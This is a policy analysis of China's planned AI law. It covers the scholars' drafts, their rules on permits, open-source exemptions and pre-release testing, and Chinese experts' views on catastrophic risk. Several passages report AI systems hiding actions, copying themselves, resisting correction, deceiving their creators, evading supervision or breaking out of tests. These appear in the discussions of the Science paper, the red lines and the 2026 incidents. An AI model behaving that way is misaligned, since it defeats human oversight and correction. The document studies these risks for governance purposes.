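The 15th Five-Year Plan endorses a related idea, "trigger-based regulation". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains that regulators let a technology spread and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. The state often delays sweeping legislation until the problems are clear and politically important. She thinks this tolerance was central to the early growth of China's internet companies, and that the government now treats generative AI similarly. The drawback is that policy can change sharply. The last crackdown on technology companies frightened investors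 and entrepreneurs.

Waiting for a visible problem before regulating could do more harm with frontier AI. Waiting is tolerable with an addictive news feed because regulators can correct it afterwards, but they may not be able to do so if the first clear sign of trouble is an engineered disease outbreak. James Zhang and colleagues compare emergency preparedness to fire safety and say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes.

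Their proposal would keep the trigger but move it earlier, so that a test result would set off the response instead of an accident. Regulators would require each frontier developer to maintain a "frontier safety policy", a document in which the company commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability. The company could update its tests as the technology changed, which should appeal to supporters of agile governance.

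Agile governance is compatible with a statute. The State Council's information office called for both agile governance and faster AI legislation in its May 2025 white paper on national security, as Concordia AI noted. A law could specify who may revise the detailed rules and how quickly, without including the rules themselves.

### A law to help the industry

Both the cabinet and the legislature say they are legislating for AI's "sound development", which could describe a law meant mainly to support companies. Zhi told *Legal Daily* that the legislation should emphasize innovation by guaranteeing state support for research, protecting intellectual property, and providing regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under relaxed rules. The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 reported in *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* that when the planning agency's spokesman promised an AI law,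 he also expressed concern about AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

Local legislation already shows what such a law might look like. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022, and many more places are now following, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state news magazine Liaowang. Hangzhou and Guangdong consulted the public on drafts between July and September 2026. Drafts in Jiangsu province and in four cities, including Nanjing and Suzhou, had reached their first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for its third.

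The drafts all have "promotion" in their titles, and much of their content is about promoting AI, with provisions on computing power, public datasets and long-term investment. Several support one-person companies, and the Hangzhou and Guangdong drafts have clauses on the "token economy", named after the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and sell their services. But the drafts also contain firmer safety duties than the 2022 regulations did. They bring together the existing requirements for security assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labels. For high-risk uses, they keep the pre-launch assessment that Shenzhen and Shanghai introduced, with lighter requirements for other uses.

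A law to promote AI could also address safety, but it might mostly repeat safety duties that companies already have. Liaowang cites recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training as a reason to make AI more explainable. It then describes provisions from Jiangsu that would give people a right to an explanation when an algorithm's decision in fields such as health care or finance may affect their interests. Provisions it describes from Hangzhou would make algorithm providers assess fairness and explainability. These duties may help patients and borrowers, but they would do little to stop an agent from misbehaving before release.

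Experts and local legislators told Liaowang that only national legislation could settle responsibility for AI, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. Zhang Linghan described the local laws as exploratory steps toward national ones. Scholars are already proposing laws without waiting for the local results. Caixin's list of related coverage in November included a suggested AI law from Zhejiang University, published in October.

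### What a law could add for advanced models

Penalties are the simplest case, because the ministry rules set such light ones. In 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace regulator announced action against three companies that it had ordered to take AI services offline. According to Geopolitechs, the companies had put the services back online without approval or adequate safeguards. The regulator summoned them, ordered them to correct the violations and opened investigations. Geopolitechs called this the first publicly disclosed penalty case of its kind.

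The original order plainly did not frighten the companies much. But the sites in the regulator's notice did things like clone voices and fake pictures of public figures, so the case is weak evidence of how a leading developer would respond to an order to suspend its main product. A statute could set fines large enough to matter to both kinds of company. Legislators could also do this without a general AI law, by raising the penalties in the statutes that the Measures already rely on.

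The argument for a single regulator is stronger. Today the CAC, the industry ministry and others share the work, and a rule from one ministry cannot settle what another may do. The legislature can assign responsibility for all of them, as Dai's framework would. This would make clear, before an emergency, who can order tests of a dangerous model or halt its release. But the ministries might not accept a single regulator, because they help draft the law and each has an interest in keeping its share of the work.

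The most important addition for frontier AI is a set of duties that apply before deployment. Whether these require a new law depends on which models the state wants to cover. James Zhang and colleagues note that the standard behind the CAC's security assessment contains precise numerical thresholds, which they take as a sign that regulators would also be willing to set standards for capabilities. They recommend that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk. For public chatbots, the CAC could probably do much of this by revising its own rules and the standard.

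A model that a company uses only internally is a harder case, because the Measures do not cover it. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry cannot create new duties without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. The Cybersecurity Law's general language on monitoring and evaluating AI risk might provide that basis, but a company could reasonably doubt that this language requires it to test an unreleased model. A statute that clearly required such testing would remove the doubt.

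China could regulate frontier AI without a comprehensive statute. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. China could pass a small-incision law of the same kind, or the State Council could issue a regulation, without first settling copyright, employment and the other issues a general law would have to cover. Advocates of frontier safety rules therefore have less at stake in the debate over a comprehensive law than it might seem, because a general law could omit their concerns and a narrow one could address them sooner.

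### What a law might freeze

China's own standards show the danger of fixing details too early. A draft standard for generative AI called for 30 percent of the labels companies used to train their models to be "security annotations", meaning labels intended to reduce risk. About a year later, the final version required 3 percent, along with at least 200 examples for each type of risk, Concordia AI reported. The standards committee could make this tenfold correction easily, but the legislature would have had to amend the law if it had put the original figure in a statute.

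A law's entire focus can also become outdated. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at CUPL, told Liaowang that when Shenzhen and Shanghai legislated in 2022, large models had not yet drawn public attention and the aim was to help an industry get established. A national law passed that year would have contained little about the systems that now worry people most.

These examples are a reason to keep numbers and particular technologies out of the law, but a much weaker reason not to specify which developers have duties, which agency is in charge, and when that agency may stop a release. Legislators could leave the tests and thresholds to standards, which the committee can revise.

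A comprehensive law could also make the present system's gaps permanent. Wang Ruomeng said the government would draw on China's governance experience in writing the law, and Zhi wants to give the rules on filing and security assessment higher legal status. If the legislature simply wrote the existing checks, which mostly concern content, into the law, it would give them more force without adding any duty to test for dangerous abilities.

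## What would the scholars' draft laws require of advanced models?

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the Chinese government has not published an official draft of its AI law, so the only clauses available to read are in the scholars' drafts. Apart from the Zhejiang University proposal of October 2026, there are three: the CASS group's Model Law, the CUPL group's Scholars' Draft and Nanjing University's AI Basic Law draft.

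None of these texts is legally binding, but some of their authors are close to the government. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), the experts behind the second version of the Model Law included government advisers on AI legislation. Six legal academics from different universities and Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, wrote the Scholars' Draft.

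The drafts disagree about whether a company should need the state's permission before it builds or releases a powerful model. The Model Law would require permission for some models. The Scholars' Draft would mostly let companies go ahead without permission and have the state supervise the important models afterwards.

### How the negative list works

The Model Law depends on a negative list, which names the AI products and services that need a permit. The 2023 version, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would work like this:

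1. A new regulator, the National AI Office, leads the writing of the list. It considers how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, or obtained or used it illegally (Article 23).
2. The office publishes the list at least six months before the law takes effect and revises it periodically (Articles 23 and 73).
3. A company whose product is on the list needs a permit before it begins research and development, as well as before it offers the product to anyone (Article 24).
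4. To qualify, the company must be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialists in safety and human supervision, an emergency response mechanism and a safety assessment report, among other things (Articles 25 and 26).
5. The office checks the paperwork within 10 working days. It then has 45 days from accepting the application to decide, and can take 10 more (Article 27).
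6. The permit covers a stated period and scope. If technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk, the company has to apply again (Article 29). After a major incident or repeated smaller ones, the office can suspend the permit, and it can revoke the permit if the problems continue (Article 28).

A company whose product is not on the list avoids all of this. Instead, it files basic information and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days after launch (Article 44), and the regulator must accept the filing if the papers are complete (Article 45). This looks lighter than today's model filing, which lawyers advise companies to finish before launch, but a public chatbot might still face the existing checks because Article 39 keeps any safety evaluation that other national rules require.

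### Why its authors think the list spares ordinary developers

Members of both drafting teams explained their choices in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays published in a Beihang University journal in May 2024. Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, compared the list with sorting all AI into grades of risk. His group worried that the technology was changing too fast to define the grades clearly. Companies would then not know which grade they were in, which would make it harder to plan and more expensive to comply. With a list, a company only has to check whether its product is on it.

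The second version of the Model Law, published in April 2024, further reduced the burden on companies. Zhou Hui said that a company with an unlisted product would have to file only if the product had more than a certain number of users, so companies that only did research and development or whose services were still small would not have to file. *Navigating AI's uncharted waters*, a comparison with the European Union's AI Act published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also concluded that the design reduces the burden on early-stage technology.

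This should work for most developers, because most AI products are not dangerous and their makers would rarely deal with the regulator. But it relies heavily on the list. If the list omitted a dangerous model with a small audience, the regulator might not even receive a filing about it.

### What outside readers objected to

The first detailed reactions in English came within the month, from Webster and Zhou (2023), in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, and four other contributors to the same forum. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high risk. The lawyer Mingli Shi made the same complaint from the industry's side, writing that a long, broad or vague list could hold back the technology it was supposed to protect, and that the draft gave no criteria to prevent this.

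Article 23 requires the regulator to consider importance and possible harm, but these criteria are so general that two officials could apply them honestly and produce completely different lists. The text would allow the list to name either uses, such as controlling a power grid, or abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws. Zhou Hui's essay on the second version explained who could skip filing, but not what would put a model on the list.

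Frontier models cause another difficulty, because a company has to apply for a permit before development begins, when it may not know what the model will be able to do. Developers often discover a dangerous ability by testing a model they have already trained. Article 29 deals with changes in risk, but only for companies that already have a permit. The 2023 draft has no rule for a company that starts work on an unlisted model and ends up with a dangerous one. In *人工智能负面清单管理模式的功能定位和实现路径* (2025), an article on how an AI negative list should function, Zhang Xinyu describes the broader conflict between uncertain risks and a law that is supposed to be predictable.

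Shi also doubted that a new office would end the overlap between regulators. The Personal Information Protection Law had already given the CAC a coordinating role in privacy, but several agencies still shared the work. She thought the law would have to give a National AI Office explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and limit the powers of existing agencies. Article 12 of the Model Law only requires other departments to cooperate closely. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Qiheng Chen added that nobody could define the new office's jurisdiction without first deciding which AI harms existing laws could not handle.

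Chen also criticized the draft for not treating open-source models differently, although their makers are sometimes researchers who can't afford continuous compliance work. The second version changed this. IAPP reports that it lets a company escape legal liability if it provides AI free of charge and with enough transparency. A provider can also have its liability reduced or waived if it shows that it follows a national compliance system and has taken suitable safety measures. This version would also give open-source AI tax incentives, a foundation and a place in government purchasing.

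The third version followed in March 2025. Yang Xingfang's report for Legal Daily, *智能向善的新解法* (2025), singled out two additions: ethics governance throughout a system's life, and a mechanism for reassessing and adjusting policy. The English edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, explains that officials would have to check whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology and its safety problems. This partly addresses the fear that a statute would freeze the rules. The third version also introduced protection for whistleblowers and kept the negative list.

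### Extra duties for foundation models

Article 43 of the Model Law sets separate rules for companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The rules apply whether or not a model is on the negative list. Developers must manage risks to national security and the public, look after their models and data properly, help the companies that build on their models to comply, and stop serving any that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish an annual social responsibility report.

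The outside body is the most unusual of these requirements, and Zhou Hui's later academic work helps to explain its appeal. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, Zhou (2024) argues that foundation model companies are crucial to safety because they can find, assess and reduce risks in their own models. But he also argues that their self-governance falls short because their governance bodies lack authority and do not represent enough people, their ethical rules are too abstract, they have too little computing power for testing, risks are hard to assess, and they favour their own interests. An outside body could help with the last of these problems if it could see the test results and had some way to act on them. Article 43 gives it a supervisory role but no power to stop a release.

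The article also leaves "foundation model" undefined, as Jason Zhou noticed. A small model that a university trains for others to adapt might count, and would then need its own outside supervisors. According to IAPP, the second version kept the special duties and added a duty to invest enough in managing safety risks.

### Supervising "critical AI" without a permit

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the English text of the Scholars' Draft, drops the negative list. It places the heaviest duties on "critical AI". Article 50 divides this category into AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws and regulations can add to the category.

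The state decides which AI is critical and notifies the provider, which then has seven working days to register (Articles 53 and 62). The provider must have a dedicated safety department and a named person in charge (Article 52). It must also assess its risks at least once a year and report to the regulator (Article 54), warn users of risks it discovers (Article 55), and keep an emergency plan (Article 56). Officials can conduct random inspections and tests, and hold emergency drills.

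In her essay for Yang and colleagues, Zhang Linghan said this would relieve ordinary developers and still keep AI safe. She repeated the official line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and argued that the law should suit China's position as a "leading chaser" by allowing companies some room for error. Her co-drafter Zhao Jingwu wrote with Zhou Ruijue that by the spring of 2024 the risks had become fairly stable and easy to sort into types, and that even newer products had produced nothing far beyond what legislators could imagine.

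The threshold in Article 50 would catch large models, but it has no numbers. It also measures size and popularity, which are only rough signs of danger. Zhang's essay described the category as foundation models with a certain level of capability, which is closer to the real concern but isn't what Article 50 says. If a model must reach all three levels, as the English wording suggests, a new model with no users could not count as critical until after its release.

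Article 77 comes closer to the concerns of frontier safety researchers. It requires developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe through "value alignment" and other technical means, assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to regulators. These duties apply even without a critical AI notice. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields, so today's leading chatbots would probably qualify. But Article 77 doesn't specify which tests to run or what should happen if the results are bad.

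The CUPL-led group would leave regulation with the existing ministries, under a national coordination mechanism (Articles 58 and 59). Cheng Ying wrote in Yang and colleagues' collection that general-purpose models touch too many fields for one regulator's remit, a point she drew from a British government white paper. She wanted the law to leave room for later reform of the agencies. She also reported that companies already struggled to tell model evaluations from ethics reviews, and asked for a single assessment system.

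### The two longer drafts side by side

The table uses the 2023 text of the Model Law, with later changes where they matter. Article numbers are in brackets.

| | Model Law | Scholars' Draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New National AI Office (12, 51) | Existing ministries, with a coordination mechanism (58–60) |
| Powerful models | Negative list (23); "foundation models", undefined (43) | "Critical AI", including large foundation models (50); general-purpose AI (77) |
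| Permission | Permit for listed AI before development or release (24) | Licence only where another law or regulation demands one (49) |
| Filing | Unlisted AI, after launch (44); version 2.0 exempts small providers | Critical AI, after official notice (53) |
| Before release | Safety testing (33); risk management (38) | Safety risk assessment, by the company or a third party (42) |
| After release | Audit every two years (46); yearly public report on foundation models (43) | Yearly assessment of critical AI (54); random inspections (62) |
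| Incidents | Provider tells users and the regulator (34) | Major incidents go to the regulator (43); for critical AI, any incident (56) |
| Human control | People can take over listed AI at any time (50) | Human supervision for all AI (9); means of manual supervision for critical AI (55) |
| Whistleblowers | Anyone may report unlawful work on listed AI (31); version 3.0 adds protection | Regulators accept reports (60); no protection |
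| Open source | No exemption; version 2.0 adds conditional relief from liability | Free and open-source AI is outside the law (95) |
| Largest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (61) | 50 million yuan or 5% (82) |

The fines in both drafts would far exceed the 100,000 yuan maximum in the 2022 algorithm rules, and a fine of 4 or 5 percent of revenue would be significant for a leading developer. The Scholars' Draft would also let regulators temporarily bar the responsible managers from senior posts. Both drafts allow lighter treatment for companies that can show they have a working compliance system (Article 69 of the Model Law, Article 93 of the Scholars' Draft).

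The penalty provisions in the 2023 Model Law seem to contain accidental cross-reference errors. Article 61 punishes companies that break Articles 34 to 51. That range leaves out Article 33, the duty to test before release, and ends with a list of the regulator's own tasks. Article 63, on working without a permit, refers to Article 32, which is about answering the public's questions. Most likely someone renumbered the draft without updating the references, which would need to be fixed before the text was copied into a bill.

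Neither draft gives a deadline in hours for reporting an incident. The Model Law goes further in requiring companies to share news of incidents with each other. If an incident exposes a problem that began in development, the developer must warn every other provider using the model and suspend or withdraw the model until the problem is solved (Article 34). This is valuable because one flaw in a foundation model can affect hundreds of products.

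### Nanjing's short basic law

Chen Kun and other Nanjing scholars published a draft basic law on AI in April 2026. According to Concordia AI, it runs to 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the other drafts, and Article 2 leaves the details to later rules. The draft is one of four parallel laws that Chen had earlier proposed. The other three would cover risk regulation, innovation and the public sector's use of AI.

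The draft sorts AI by risk, as the EU does. Article 25 prohibits certain uses, including those that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors or carry out unlawful mass surveillance. Article 26 lists high-risk activities, most of them familiar, such as the use of AI in courts, hospitals, banks and critical infrastructure. But one group in Concordia AI's summary depends on what a system can do. It covers AI that could trigger systemic risk because it can spread material widely or across borders, make decisions automatically, produce deepfakes and similar content, or mobilise the public.

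Most of these capabilities concern the spread of content and influence over the public, which are also the main focus of the current rules. They do not include hacking or helping with biological weapons, but a regulator could still cover models that can do these things under another part of Article 26, which refers to threats to life, safety and major property.

Articles 29 to 36 give developers, providers, deployers and users different duties, and Articles 37 to 42 give rights to people affected by AI. Like the framework law Dai Xin wants, Chen's draft should go out of date slowly, but it would postpone most of the decisions that frontier developers care about.

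### A company about to publish a risky model

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a very capable model and plans to publish its weights next week, free for anyone to download. The company's tests show that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

The 2023 Model Law would cover a company that offers an advanced model to the public. Article 71 includes models in its definition of AI, and it counts anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, even if they don't charge for it. The next question is whether the model is on the law's negative list. One ground for listing is harm to national security through illegal use, so a sensible regulator might well include models with strong hacking abilities.

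If the model is on the list, the company needs a permit before it starts development and also needs one to release the weights. The National AI Office can refuse, and if the company publishes the weights anyway, the office can order it to stop and fine it up to 4 percent of its annual revenue (Article 63). The company might be unable to qualify, because Article 50 requires providers of listed AI to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs on its own. A company can do this while the model runs on its own servers, but not once it runs on other people's computers. Read strictly, the article would prevent anyone from openly releasing a listed model, although the draft never mentions weights.

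If the model is not on the list, the company has much more freedom. It must identify the risk before release and take "reasonable and necessary measures" to control it (Article 38). As a foundation model developer, it must also manage risks to national security (Article 43). But it can judge for itself whether it has done enough, because it can file its safety self-assessment up to 10 working days after launch, when other people may already have copied the weights.

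Two clauses could still stop the release in time. Work that may affect national security has to go through a security review, whose decision is final (Article 52). If the National AI Office discovers a significant risk, it can also summon the company, and it can suspend the work if it expects harm (Article 54). But someone has to recognise the danger first. The company could argue that no review was necessary, and the draft doesn't require it to send a worrying test result to the regulator before launch. Incident reporting wouldn't help either, since no incident has happened yet.

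The later versions of the Model Law slightly change the odds that the release would go ahead. In Zhou Hui's account of version 2.0, a model on the negative list would still need a permit, and the relief for open source concerns legal liability. A company with an unlisted model might not have to file if the model fell below the user threshold, and it is unclear how a regulator would count the users of a downloaded model. Version 3.0's whistleblower protection could be more useful, because an employee who saw the test results could warn the authorities at less personal risk. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes a safe harbour for AI providers in an updated academic proposal, but it concerns liability for infringement and would not affect whether the release went ahead.

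Under the Scholars' Draft, the company could probably publish the weights without telling anyone, because Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. The risk assessment, the critical AI duties, the special rules for general-purpose AI and the fines would not apply, however capable the model was. Officials would need a power under another statute to stop the release.

Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, defended the exclusion in Yang and colleagues' collection. He argued that publishers of open models have little practical control over how others use them, and that extra duties would damage a part of the industry China needs. He is right about the lack of control, but that is also a reason to check a model that helps with cyberattacks before releasing it.

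The scope of the exclusion is still unclear. The draft does not define free or open-source AI, so a company that publishes weights but charges large businesses to use them, or keeps its training code secret, could not be sure of qualifying. Article 90 adds to the doubt because it separately excuses providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability for what others do with them, which would be unnecessary if the law never applied to such models. Perhaps the drafters meant Article 90 for open-source models that are not free. Han also described the exclusion as covering providing the model, which might leave developing it within the law, but Article 95 does not distinguish between the two.

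If the exclusion did not apply, the company would have to assess the safety risks before release, which it could do itself, and check that its protections matched them (Article 42). If regulators had already designated the model as critical AI, the company would also have to report its yearly assessments and warn users about the danger (Articles 54 and 55). Article 77 would require it to report safety results for general-purpose AI, but does not require the report before release. A regulator could order corrections or suspend the business once the company had broken a rule (Article 82). The draft gives regulators no general power to hold back a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules.

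Many companies that publish a model's weights also sell access to the same model on their own servers. The Scholars' Draft would probably cover the paid service, so the company would need a risk assessment and would have to act against users it caught breaking the law (Article 46). It would have no legal duties for the published weights, which, unlike the paid service, it could not withdraw.

Nanjing's draft would prohibit using a model for a cyberattack that harmed national security, but the company is only publishing a model. The company's lawyers would have to ask whether the release was a high-risk activity under Article 26. They could argue that hacking is not one of the listed capabilities, and a regulator could answer that the model threatens major property or could cause systemic risk. Even if the regulator won, the basic law might not contain the rules for such a release, since Chen's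 plan puts risk regulation in a separate statute.

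## How seriously do Chinese experts take catastrophic risk?

How much power regulators need over a model depends on how much damage it could do, which Chinese experts also disagree about. A few prominent scientists believe AI could wipe out humanity. Some commentators suspect that talk of extinction helps American companies. Most government advisers hold views in between, and in 2026 some of them began to sound more worried.

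Chinese experts also lack a shared vocabulary. Researchers at Tsinghua University looked for a Chinese definition of "loss of control" in AI and found none. Their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) describes two senses of the phrase. In one, a machine stops following its rules or its users' wishes. In the other, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A faulty trading program would fit the first sense, while an AI that resisted being switched off would fit both. Two experts who call for preventing loss of control may therefore have very different events in mind.

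### Scientists who fear for human survival

Zeng Yi has given some of the bluntest warnings. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. He argued that the near-term risk comes from people having no good protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses, and the long-term risk from nobody having given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) a practical reason to protect humanity.

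Andrew Yao and Xue Lan made a related argument in a 2024 *Science* paper with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that companies are racing to build systems that act on their own, though nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A capable system with the wrong goals might copy itself, hide its actions and resist correction. They thought extinction was one possible result. They wanted large developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to be ready to license the most capable models or halt their development.

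Xue's signature suggests that experts' preferred rules are an unreliable guide to their fears. He is the senior scholar behind agile governance, which critics could easily mistake for a lack of concern, but a person can want quick, flexible rules because the danger is changing fast.

In March 2024, Yao also signed a statement in Beijing proposing "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its creators.

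The Chinese government has not treated such views as disreputable. Governments and international bodies nominated the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that Bengio chaired. Zeng was still the panel's Chinese member when the report came out in January 2025, eighteen months after his remarks to the Security Council. This suggests officials could tolerate his opinion or find it useful abroad, though they may not have shared it.

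Among the lawyers, Zhou Hui has proposed one of the strongest government powers. According to Concordia AI, he wrote in late 2025 that future superintelligent systems could threaten human existence, citing leading AI scientists. He wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. His group's 2023 Model Law would already have let a regulator suspend a company's work, but the new power would belong to the cabinet and could apply to a whole technology.

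### How CAICT ranks the risks

In their late-2025 report, CAICT's researchers ranked loss of control below data leaks by chatbots.

They judge each risk by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology. Concordia AI's summary of the report gives the following combinations.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
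| High | High | High | The risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks by chatbot services in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness or loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited reach, or no threat yet to the physical world | Not specified | May still be at the proof-of-concept stage | AI applications in emerging fields |

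CAICT would rank the risks differently if it multiplied severity by likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI disaster had a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a billion people. The expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, far worse than almost any data leak. CAICT's method gives much more weight to whether a risk is close at hand.

The scoring may also count the technology's immaturity twice. Loss of control scores low on likelihood largely because the technology is immature, and then low on maturity as well. A risk from a future system would be unlikely to rank high under these rules, however severe it was.

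This approach is defensible because the ranking is meant to help set priorities for governance measures, and regulators can do more today about a chatbot that leaks data than about a system that doesn't exist yet. CAICT's researchers also want long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. In the preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), they call for a "dynamic" view of AI safety, so they presumably expect some priorities to change.

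Under these criteria, experiments in which existing systems evade supervision could move loss of control up CAICT's list, because they bear on both likelihood and maturity. Better arguments about the severity of the harm should make little difference, since CAICT already rates it as very high. To reach the top priority, the risk would have to appear in systems that people already use or test. Waiting for that is sensible for harms that start small and give warning, but dangerous if the first serious failure is irreversible.

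Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in CAICT's report, which is puzzling because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. These risks can arise when someone deliberately misuses an AI, even if the AI remains under human control.

In November 2025 the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, warned that people could remove a model's safety training and use it to help obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She wanted more cooperation through the UN, since international documents on AI are mostly non-binding and the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system.

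### The national security argument

Lu Chuanying, the international relations scholar at Tongji University, would treat the most serious AI risks as a matter of national security. In China, this label could bring in the security ministries and give officials a reason to prepare for something that has never happened, as military planners routinely do. CAICT's demand that risks be likely in the near term would then carry less weight. The drawback is that security agencies seldom publish what they learn, so outside scientists might find it harder to check their work.

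In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, applied this worst-case thinking to an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng argued that existing research treats AI as an ordinary social risk and focuses on controlling the process and the result, with too little attention to who creates the risk and how it affects later generations. He recommended safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Besides runaway machines, the harms he wanted to prevent under the "Chernobyl" label include AI's energy consumption and the breakdown of social ties.

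Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that treating AI like nuclear technology leads people to overlook how differently the two technologies work and cause harm. It also leads them to picture today's competition as another Cold War between two powers, ignoring everyone else involved. Su and Jia still want international cooperation on AI safety, but they object to copying institutions designed for another technology.

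Senior officials have used gentler comparisons. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without them. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people fail to act on. Ding was one of the most senior Chinese officials to speak about AI risk in such terms. But his brake metaphor justified safety measures as a way to develop AI faster, so it offered little support to anyone who wanted China to slow down.

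Xi Jinping used a similar image in July 2026 when he said he wanted AI to be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He also said AI must always remain under human control, which is closer to the scientists' concern.

The fullest public statement from the security establishment came two months later. On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, which Caixin also carried. His ministry runs China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces his six risks:

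1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten political security.
2. AI makes it much cheaper to find software flaws and carry out cyberattacks.
3. Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak them by putting sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Some countries monopolise advanced technology through export controls and closed systems.
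5. AI strains public administration through biased data, opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

Chen used two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of the second risk. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and carry out complex hacks, which put China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own offensive operations. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

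Chen's list does not include loss of control, which worries Zeng. Catherine Thorbecke adds in her Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Chen's article does not mention human extinction. Chen worries about who controls a powerful model, and nearly all the dangers he describes come from people: propagandists, spies, hackers and foreign governments. He still takes one kind of catastrophic risk seriously, since a cyberattack that shut down power and water for millions of people would be a catastrophe.

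According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning. He also wants more research into chips and basic software, which would reduce China's dependence on foreign technology.

Chen's call for faster work on specific laws covering AI research and development, as well as AI use, could still help the scientists. The 2023 Measures exempt research that does not lead to a public service, so such a law could apply to a dangerous model before its release. Whoever wrote the tests would decide whether they covered loss of control.

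### People with other priorities

Many Chinese participants in the debate think that using too little AI, or having worse AI than a rival, is the greater danger. Zheng Youde (2026) made the economic case with particular care in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, separating three questions that people often confuse. The first, whether a model broke out of a test, is a matter of fact. The second, whether it could do the same in ordinary use and how much damage would follow, is a judgement about risk. The third, whether to pause development, is a political choice that the answers to the first two do not settle.

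Zheng concluded that the incidents of 2026 justified tighter control of the behaviour already observed and more study of the rest, but not a general pause. He also wanted governments to weigh what would be lost through delay, citing a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises global output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 if countries narrow the digital divide and adopt suitable policies.

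That figure is a good argument against keeping useful AI out of hospitals and factories, but it helps much less in deciding how to treat the few most capable models. Much of the gain could come from wider use of existing systems, and an extra month of testing for a new frontier model would barely affect it. So someone could accept all of Zheng's economics and still favour strict checks before release.

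Zheng was suspicious of the companies giving the warnings because they kept racing to build stronger models. He thought this did not prove that they were spreading fear on purpose, but he would not rule out that they were using safety to strengthen their market position. Chinese state media have been less careful, attacking American calls to slow down as a tactic for containing China. A company's motives are a fair reason to examine its evidence more closely, but they cannot show that the evidence is false. Zheng also warned against dismissing every warning from the people who build the models.

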